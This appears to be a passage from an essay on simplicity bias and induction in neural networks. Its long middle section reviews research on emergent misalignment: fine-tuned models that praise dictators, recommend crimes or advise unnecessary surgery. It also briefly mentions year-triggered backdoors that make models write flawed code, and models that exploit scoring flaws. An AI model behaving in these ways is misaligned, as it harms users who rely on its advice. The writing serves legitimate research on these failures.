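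With both parts in hand, one can predict when a learner should give up a proxy for the intended feature. The labels contain some randomness that no model can remove, so only the excess loss above that minimum matters for the comparison. Suppose that a model based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.30 bits per example, while a model based on the shape of the digit takes 2,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The totals are:

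| Training examples | Colour model | Digit model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 + 300 = 500 | 2,000 + 50 = 2,050 |
| 7,200 | 200 + 2,160 = 2,360 | 2,000 + 360 = 2,360 |
| 20,000 | 200 + 6,000 = 6,200 | 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 |

The switch comes where the totals are equal:

N = (2,000 − 200) ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 1,800 ÷ 0.25 = 7,200.

The digit model adds a fixed 1,800 bits to the message but saves a quarter of a bit on each example, so its message is shorter than the colour model's only when there are more than 7,200 examples.

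If the proxy predicts the training labels exactly as well as the intended feature does, as when the coin is always at the right-hand end, the denominator is zero and no amount of data will make the model switch from one to the other.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made pictures with three features that a network could use to predict a label, which is whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit is also coloured red or green, and the last column of pixels carries a *watermark*, a pattern of 32 black or white dots. The pictures are split into two groups. In the first, high digits are red and low ones are green, and in the second the colours are swapped. Each group's watermarks come from a different bank of random patterns, so a network that has memorised the patterns can tell which group a picture is in.

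In the first scenario, the pictures had no useful watermark, and three quarters of them belonged to the first group. The rule "red means high" was therefore right 75 per cent of the time, while the digit's shape always indicated the correct label. A predictor that uses only colour needs at least about 0.81 bits per label, and one that reads digits perfectly needs almost none. As the theory predicts, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

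In the second scenario, more data did harm. The two groups were equally large, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels before choosing the colours, so shape was right only 85 per cent of the time and left at least 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, but using them meant memorising 100 patterns. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermark when they had a lot, which would make them fail on pictures from a group they had never seen. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network on the intended feature, because the alternative is still too complex to be worth learning.

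The rule these networks learned has the form of Goodman's predicate. High digits are red if the watermark comes from the first bank, and green otherwise. An ordinary network can learn a predicate that switches, but how easily it does so depends on how hard the switching condition is to recognise. The switch is easy to learn with two patterns in each bank and hard with fifty. Unlike fleaving the coin, though, this switch improved performance in training, because the training pictures came from both groups.

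To measure each feature's prequential cost separately, the researchers trained networks on pictures in which every other feature was shuffled, so that only that feature could predict the label. They used these costs to calculate the dataset size at which the shortest description should switch from one feature to another. To test this, they trained new networks on unshuffled pictures at many dataset sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time in the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell, which showed what each network relied on.

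They repeated this with noisier colours, noisier labels and larger or smaller banks of watermarks. Making colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier, and enlarging the banks delayed the switch to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings. The main discrepancy was that real networks switched gradually, using both features to some extent around the switching point, whereas the theory covers only predictors that use one or the other.

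That is an impressive result for a theory of simplicity, but each feature's complexity was measured from the learning curves of the same kind of network on the same kind of picture. The experiment therefore tests whether the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts the outcome when features compete. The prediction could have failed, for instance if learning colour first had kept networks from learning shape, as it partly did in Brown and Young's mazes. The experiment also used only one small ReLU architecture, because prequential coding requires training so many networks from scratch.

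Marty and colleagues say in a footnote that the description length depends on the learner, since a learning algorithm can have any amount of prior knowledge about the task built in. Pretraining is one way to build it in. A learner with a built-in digit reader might need 200 bits to describe shape and 2,000 to describe colour. With the excess losses in the table, it would use shape from the first example and never switch to colour.

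So a ranking of features by simplicity can predict what a network learns without being representation-free. A representation-free ranking probably could not do as well, because it would have to put the digit and the photograph in the same order for every network, and Teney and colleagues changed which of them a network learned by changing its activation function. A realist may be right that one of those networks followed true simplicity less closely than the other, but predicting what that network will learn still requires knowing which features are simple for it.

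### How much room a solution has

Prequential coding measures a model's price by how quickly a learner acquires it. A different approach looks at how precisely training has to set the weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the idea that networks generalise because the solutions that generalise occupy a large volume in the space of possible weights, and treats this as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a rival explanation. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the notion of volume precise. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings whose average error is within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

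V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

leaving out a factor that changes more slowly. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. With two weights and an error of w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect and the error is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Demanding an error 100 times smaller then shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. Pointing to the smaller region takes about 6.6 more bits for the disc and 3.3 for the strip, which is why a low coefficient goes with a short description. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proves a general version of this link, in which the local learning coefficient, the same quantity for the region around one particular solution, helps to determine the length of a two-part code for large datasets.

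Relabelling the weights smoothly and reversibly changes c but not the coefficient λ, because it stretches volumes by only a limited amount. But λ is defined only for a given model and data distribution, since the model determines what each setting of the weights computes and the data determine how much each error counts. In principle, one could estimate the local coefficient for an agent that fetches the coin and for one that goes to the right-hand end, even if both play every training level perfectly. Comparing the estimates would show which agent is surrounded by a larger volume of weights that perform about as well, for that architecture and those levels.

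## Fine-tuned language models: harmful in one field or harmful everywhere

Researchers have compared two learned rules in this way inside large language models, and the rule that people found natural did worse. Developers first *pretrain* such a model to predict a huge amount of text, then train it to be a helpful and harmless assistant. They or their customers may later *fine-tune* it, that is, train it further on a small set of examples. If every example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the model could learn to give bad advice only in medicine or to be harmful in general, since both rules fit the examples.

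Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can learn something like the second rule. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from one field to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*. Soligo, Turner and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. The paper uses this surprising result to study which generalisations language models learn easily.

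### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

Soligo and colleagues had a language model write harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, with a correct answer and a subtly incorrect answer to each. They fine-tuned chat models on the incorrect answers, asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, and had another language model judge the replies. Every model they tested, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned while remaining coherent. One reply recommended that doctors perform unnecessary surgery to earn extra money.

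In an early round of these experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't separate the two behaviours. The model still became generally harmful when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the general harm disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

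The team obtained the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL.

Here KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how much the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original model's on questions outside medicine. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions, so it was able to learn the narrow rule. Weaker penalties could produce a model that seemed harmful only in medicine, but scaling up the change from fine-tuning made it give harmful answers to general questions again.

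### Efficiency and stability

The team then compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds. One was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. The other two were *low-rank adapters*, often called LoRA, which leave a table of weights W frozen and add the product of two much thinner tables:

new weights = W + AB.

The rank is the number of columns in A, and the team used ranks 1 and 32. In the early round, all three kinds acted at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

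A solution is *efficient* if it achieves a low loss with a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the parameters. The team scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solutions achieved lower losses at smaller norms. Even at the size where its loss was lowest, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the general solution of the same kind.

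To test *stability*, they mixed noise into each solution:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the trained solution, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount. If the noise is as long as the solution, the mixture keeps the same length. With ε = 0.6, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 of the original solution. At every level of noise they tried, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general one's.

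The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty and continued training on medical examples alone. The models became generally harmful again. Adding the penalty to a generally harmful model eventually made it learn the narrow rule, but this result is less informative because the penalty directly punishes the general rule. The medical examples don't punish either rule, so the return to general harm shows a bias in the model or its training.

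The narrow solutions that training found had a higher loss than the general ones, so this isn't a perfect tie, unlike the case in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. A flawless version of the narrow rule would predict the medical examples as well as the general rule does, so the difference presumably reflects how hard it is to fit the condition "if the question is medical" into a small adapter.

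A weakness of the norm is that, unlike the loss, it depends on the units of the weights. Suppose the general solution changes two weights by 2 and 1, and the narrow solution changes them by 1 and 3. The norms are √5, or about 2.2, and √10, or about 3.2. If the values that the second weight multiplies are made four times as large, and the weight itself a quarter as large, the network computes the same thing and each solution's loss stays the same. But the two solutions now change the weights by (2, 0.25) and (1, 0.75). Their norms are about 2.0 and 1.25, so the narrow solution now has the smaller norm. The norm in the original units is still a reasonable way to predict what training will do, because training adjusts the weights as the network stores them.

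The narrow rule is favoured by another natural measure, how little the model's predictions change. The general rule moved them about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow rule did, on medical questions as well as general ones. A person who expects fine-tuning to change behaviour as little as possible will therefore expect the narrow rule, even though the general rule changes the weights less.

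| Measure | Which solution it favours | What it is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predictions | narrow | the original model and the questions |
| Training loss | general | the examples and the type of adapter |
| Size of the change in weights | general | the units in which the network stores values |
| Robustness to noise | general | the adapter and the kind of noise |

### A condition hidden in an adjective

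A chat model answers questions on every subject, so "give bad medical advice" is a rule with two parts: if the question is medical, answer harmfully, and otherwise answer as before. "Be harmful about everything" has no such condition, so the narrow rule is the one that resembles grue or fleaving. To a person, the narrow rule still sounds like one habit, because the English adjective "medical" makes the condition easy to miss, and the general rule sounds like a wild extrapolation from it.

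We can remove the condition from the narrow rule by defining a new word. An answer is "medful" if it is harmful and about medicine, or harmless and about something else. The narrow rule is then "always be medful", and the general rule needs a condition. But the measurements suggest that the model already has something like a concept of harmfulness, and no concept of medfulness that is as easy to use. If so, the general rule can use the existing concept alone, while the narrow rule has to add a condition to it.

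Researchers have trained models to write sound code when the prompt gives one year and flawed code when it gives the following year. Models can therefore learn grue-like rules, and the issue is how much harder those rules are to learn than simpler ones.

### Predicates from pretraining

Soligo and colleagues trace the model's tendency to learn the general solution to its pretraining. They found that the general solution changes predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same norm. They hypothesize that pretraining gives the model a broad distinction between harmful and harmless conduct because the distinction helps predict what people write. This would be a kind of entrenchment through the practice of predicting text. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiments, that a concept's "significance" is still poorly defined, and that they haven't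 tested whether their measures can predict new cases.

Other work makes a broad distinction of this kind plausible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier research that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model. The feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining data. Strengthening it increases emergent misalignment, and weakening it has the opposite effect.

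Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal state differed. The main directions of difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields, including medicine and code. He then removed these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had never had harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

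Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the examples taught. This suggests that the model used its general distinction to give the bad advice, not a separate habit for one field. But Nadaf studied only one model, with 14 billion parameters, and extracted the directions after it had been trained as an assistant, so he can't say whether pretraining created them.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the role of pretraining more directly with a small model and an artificial language in which each task has two coherent answers, neither inherently harmful. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the first everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give the second on one task in one domain. Raising the share of second answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent increased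 the spread to other domains from about 7 to 15 per cent on the hardest task. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. Pretraining can thus affect how broadly the results of fine-tuning spread, but in this experiment it mattered mainly for a task the model had not learned well.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with real text and found no such influence. It compared four models whose pretraining data treated AI in different ways. All four became emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. That counts against the idea that models learn general harmfulness mainly from writing about dangerous AI. They could still learn it from writing about people, since the pretraining data for all four presumably included a great deal about human liars and criminals.

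### Could a faulty condition be to blame?

Perhaps models learn the general rule rather than the narrow one because the narrow rule requires them to recognise which questions are medical, and they sometimes fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally harmful model gives the training answer a probability of 0.8 on every medical question. A narrow model gives it 0.9 when it recognises the question as medical and 0.01 when it doesn't. If the loss on an answer with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, the general model's loss is 0.32 bits per answer. The narrow model's loss is 0.15 bits when it recognises the question and 6.64 bits when it doesn't. If it misses 5 per cent of the questions, its average loss is 0.48 bits, which is higher than the general model's. The two averages are equal at a miss rate of about 2.6 per cent.

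A capable language model probably recognises most medical questions. Even if it treated every doubtful question as medical, that wouldn't make it praise dictators. A more modest version of the explanation is that a rule with a condition can be slightly wrong in more ways, so training takes longer to reach a good version of it. This would explain why the narrow rule is harder to learn, so it isn't an alternative to the claim that the rule is harder.

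Models learn conditions when the examples require them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes that contained poison if and only if they contained fish or seafood. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisoned, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the usual general questions. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent were when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes gave the model cases in which the condition fails, which purely medical training lacks. The model still generalised from poisoning fish dishes to other harmful conduct, but it kept a condition about the sea.

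Changing the training schedule also doesn't seem to make a model learn the narrow rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the size of the training steps changed over time while teaching one model to give risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. On the larger sets of test questions, the biggest improvement among schedules with similar or lower loss was about 5 points out of 100.

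### Could the data be to blame?

The bad advice that Soligo and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from a language model instructed to be subtly wrong. All of its thousands of answers followed that one short instruction, which may be easier for a model to learn than being wrong only about medicine. If so, the result might be weak evidence about the effects of other harmful examples.

Fine-tuning on answers written by people has a similar effect, though. Zhang and colleagues took questions from an online chemistry forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted reply to each. Both sets produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted replies produced more. Since even the upvoted replies had this effect, part of it may come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training rather than from anything the models learned from bad advice.

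The form of the fine-tuning data strongly affects how much misalignment it causes. In Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues' *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers that a model derived from the same content did. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of several datasets and changed only the format. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent when the examples took the form of code rather than advice.

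Attempts to undo the damage face the same problem. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, so the model could have used length as a proxy for good advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, so their result is more a warning about interpreting such experiments than a refutation of the effect.

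### Overlapping features

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that networks represent features as overlapping directions. When fine-tuning strengthens one feature, it also strengthens neighbouring features, in proportion to how similar their directions are. In several model families, the researchers found that features of data that causes misalignment lie closer to harmful features than features of other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5 per cent, much more than removing examples at random did.

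This account can explain why the narrow solution needs a larger norm. Suppose that "bad medical advice" and "general harm" are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving one unit in the first direction also moves 0.6 units in the second. Making the same progress in the first without moving in the second takes a step of length 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25, which is 25 per cent longer. With a similarity of 0.9, it would be 129 per cent longer. Overlap is therefore compatible with the claim that the narrow rule needs a larger change, and is a possible reason for it. How much larger the change must be would then depend on how this network has arranged its features.

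It also suggests that harm should fade with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues took 822 questions from real chats and measured how far each was from the average training question in the original model's internal state. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such trend. Instructing a model to act evil didn't produce a consistent trend either, so a fine-tuned model is not simply acting evil on every subject.

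### Where the boundary falls

If the harm fades with distance, "harmful everywhere" is only an approximation to what the models learn. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on one combination of field and task at a time, using three fields (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Harm spread more strongly to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field, and it spread strongly between advice and tutoring. This held for models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. So even where a model's rule has a boundary, the boundary seems to depend more on the task than on the field, whereas people drew it around medicine.

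The general solution may also differ between datasets. Soligo and colleagues report that the misalignment directions from different fine-tuned models are very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and that removing one model's direction can improve another model. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial models, but −0.04 between those from a medical model and one trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48 to 15.28 per cent.

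*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared three versions of one small Qwen model, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice respectively. Three of the five most important attention heads, components that move information between words, were the same in all three versions. Restoring each version's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misalignment, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial version. The versions may share these heads because their datasets had a similar form, since all three consisted of advice.

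Rates of misalignment are also hard to compare across studies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that these rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. They tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they showed. They consider the cause of the broad generalisation still contested.

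The evidence across models is therefore much stronger for the existence of broad misalignment than for the ranking of the two solutions. Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment with both adapters and fine-tuning of all the weights. The early comparison of efficiency and stability covered three kinds of adapter, but only one layer of one model. Agreement among the three is evidence that the result doesn't depend on a particular adapter rank, but it doesn't show what would happen in a model with a different training history.

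A model's earlier training can change how widely a newly learned behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned a behaviour while a short text at the start of the prompt gave them an unusual persona. Some of these models had first been trained on 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to write under that persona as they would by default. In all nine conditions, this earlier training made the behaviour spread more widely. For models that learned to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, under a persona called "Competitor", a measure of how narrow the behaviour stayed fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The target behaviour was the same with and without the earlier training, so how widely it spread depended on the state of the model that learned it.

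## Whether different learners arrive at the same features

Every ranking of goals so far has depended on a particular learner's architecture, training data or earlier learning. This would matter much less if all capable learners ended up with the same features. Their common concepts could then serve as the standard language for describing goals, and nobody would have to choose one. Such convergence is probably the best hope for people who want a privileged representation. Researchers can check whether networks learn the same features, whereas nobody can observe which properties the world itself favours, as Lewis held it does.

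### Concepts that two agents can translate

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls one version of this idea the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the structure of the world leads a wide variety of minds to roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that would guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

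- **Mediation.** Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Anyone can estimate it very precisely from one small region of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about distant regions by examining the molecules in that one.

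Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation. By the main theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can work it out from either part of the world alone, so it belongs to what the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can therefore be a function of every latent he might choose only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

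The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε₂ bits, then

remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is whether most tosses come up heads. The two batches nearly always give the same value for Alice's latent, so ε₂ is only 0.058 bits. Because mediation also holds exactly, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

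This gives a kind of simplicity that doesn't depend on a programming language. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it, and renaming its values makes no difference. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often store natural latents for this reason. But often neither of two latents determines the other, so the ordering doesn't rank them. It also depends on how one divides the world into X₁ and X₂, and many divisions have no natural latent.

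The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, so it does not settle the riddle of grue. Let X₁ be a batch of stones of some mineral first seen before t, and X₂ a batch first seen after t. If both agents expect the two batches to have the same colour, they can translate their concepts perfectly, with Bob saying "grue before t and bleen after" where Alice says "green". If Bob expects grue stones in both batches, he and Alice disagree about X₂, and the theorem does not apply. If both batches were first seen before t, "green" and "grue" apply to the same stones.

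The theorem also does not limit how long the translation is. Goodman's two communities could translate each other's words too, and Christiano and colleagues' direct translator may exist but be longer than the human simulator.

### Do larger networks agree more?

Whether different networks learn the same concepts is an empirical question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks that learn from either are supposed to recover the reality that casts them.

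Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 others that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the 10 other captions that the language model represents most similarly. Their score, *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models, and the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. They leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the more capable ones were more alike.

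They can prove convergence in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A *contrastive* learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, ends up with

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Pictures and captions then merely give different names to the same events, so learners on either side arrive at the same similarities. In a case study on colour, word statistics and image statistics both roughly reproduced the way people arrange colours by similarity. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the representations can agree.

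They also expect simplicity to help networks converge, because larger networks should have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer solutions available. This argument holds only if the same solutions are simple for different networks. A simplicity realist who cites the convergence as evidence would therefore be assuming part of the conclusion.

### Better baselines

Several groups have since re-examined the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. On some measures, wider models score higher by chance. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, which raises the score by chance because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

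To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

In an invented example, a raw score of 0.30 and a τ of 0.20 give 0.125. Linear *centred kernel alignment* is a global measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once. On this measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

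Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. For example, a vision model would find a car in the same pose, while a language model would find a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

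In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest that these studies reached different results partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from the change of scale. They also show that calibrating the best match over all layers can remove a trend. At two fixed layers, the middle and the last, global similarity still rose with language model size after calibration, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

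*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for global structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. It connected all the samples by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models share. This overlap also remained after calibration and grew with capability, though Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links merely join a sample to its nearest neighbour. Agreement weakened, and its growth with capability levelled off, as the paper required distances to match more closely.

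The measured agreement between vision and language models also depends on the captions. Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levelled off for recent language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions, agreement had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a broad knowledge test, but it did not correlate significantly with mathematical reasoning. The overlap between vision and language models reached just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models with the same type of input. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to estimate and correct for the distortion from using a single caption. One small sentence model agreed with a vision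 model more than any language model with 7 billion parameters did, but after the correction it fell behind a whole family of language models on video clips.

So some convergence survives better baselines. It is clearest for broad categories and neighbours, and much weaker for distances and fine detail.

### Features that people cannot see

Networks could also converge on features that people don't share. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a network misclassifies. For example, a network may confidently label an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make these errors because they rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see. Researchers had mostly treated the errors as flaws in the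 network.

They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a tiny change to the picture can remove or reverse that correlation. To test whether such features are enough for classification, they built a training set as follows:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and pick a target label at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary network classifies the picture as a cat.
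3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".

Most labels in this set look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on the set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The network was right 63.3 per cent of the time on a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of one class got the same new label, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". Relying on the visible features would then give wrong answers in the test, but the network was still right 43.7 per cent of the time.

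An alteration designed to fool one network often fools others that were trained independently. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks tend to learn similar non-robust features. If so, it is evidence that networks converge, but not that they converge on human concepts. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favor ears or a tail over a pattern that people can't see but that predicts the label equally well.

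In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner connects this result to Goodman. The past success of people's innate sense of similarity, which Quine relied on, doesn't show that other predicates are unprojectible. The features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment carried over from the training pictures to new ones, so they may be projectible even though they are alien to us. Buckner thinks some sciences might even depend on such features, and suggests that they may help networks predict how proteins fold.

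A feature can be useful for prediction without being a property of the things in the picture. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is, but the camera partly produces it. Buckner calls such features *artifacts* and proposes two ways to detect them. One is to check whether very different learning methods produce the same feature. The other is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. He doubts that intervention should be a strict requirement, because some sciences may manage without it.

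Later work gives mixed support to the idea of alien features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), in effect a test of Buckner's first kind, tried non-robust features with other training methods, such as contrastive learning, and found them much less useful there. It therefore treats them more as shortcuts for one kind of training than as general features of the world. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the blind spots of one set of weights.

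The original experiment also leaves open Goodman's question about the future, because its test pictures came from the same collection as the pictures used to make the training set. The non-robust features carried over to new pictures of the same kind, just as both green and grue apply to new emeralds examined before t.

### From shared features to shared goals

If all capable learners did end up with the same features, this would count against many switching goals. To choose which buttons to press, an agent that fetches the coin needs to know only where the coin is, while one that fleaves it also needs to know whether it is in training. Since fleaving requires all the information that fetching does and more, even Wentworth and Lorell's partial ordering ranks these two goals. Someone could reverse the ranking by renaming the buttons outside training, but the game responds to the same buttons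 either way. As before, the exceptions are switching goals that already have a single concept of their own.

The theory does not, however, favour the coin over the ordinary proxy, the right-hand end of the level. The position of either can be a natural latent, because it can be read from each of several successive frames of the game. When the coin can be anywhere, neither position determines the other, and the ordering doesn't rank them. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, each position determines the other, and the two count as one latent.

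Similarity scores can't distinguish the two either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the problem behind Fodor's frog. If an internal state responds to dogs and sometimes, in bad light, to horses, its correlations alone don't determine whether it represents dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. Even if two networks have states with identical correlations, the question remains open for both. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. For the coin agent, this would mean finding out which feature controls its movements.

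Even a perfect match would leave some rankings undecided. Suppose that one network stores Neth's features of happiness, x₁, and beauty, x₂, while another stores their scaled sum and difference,

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

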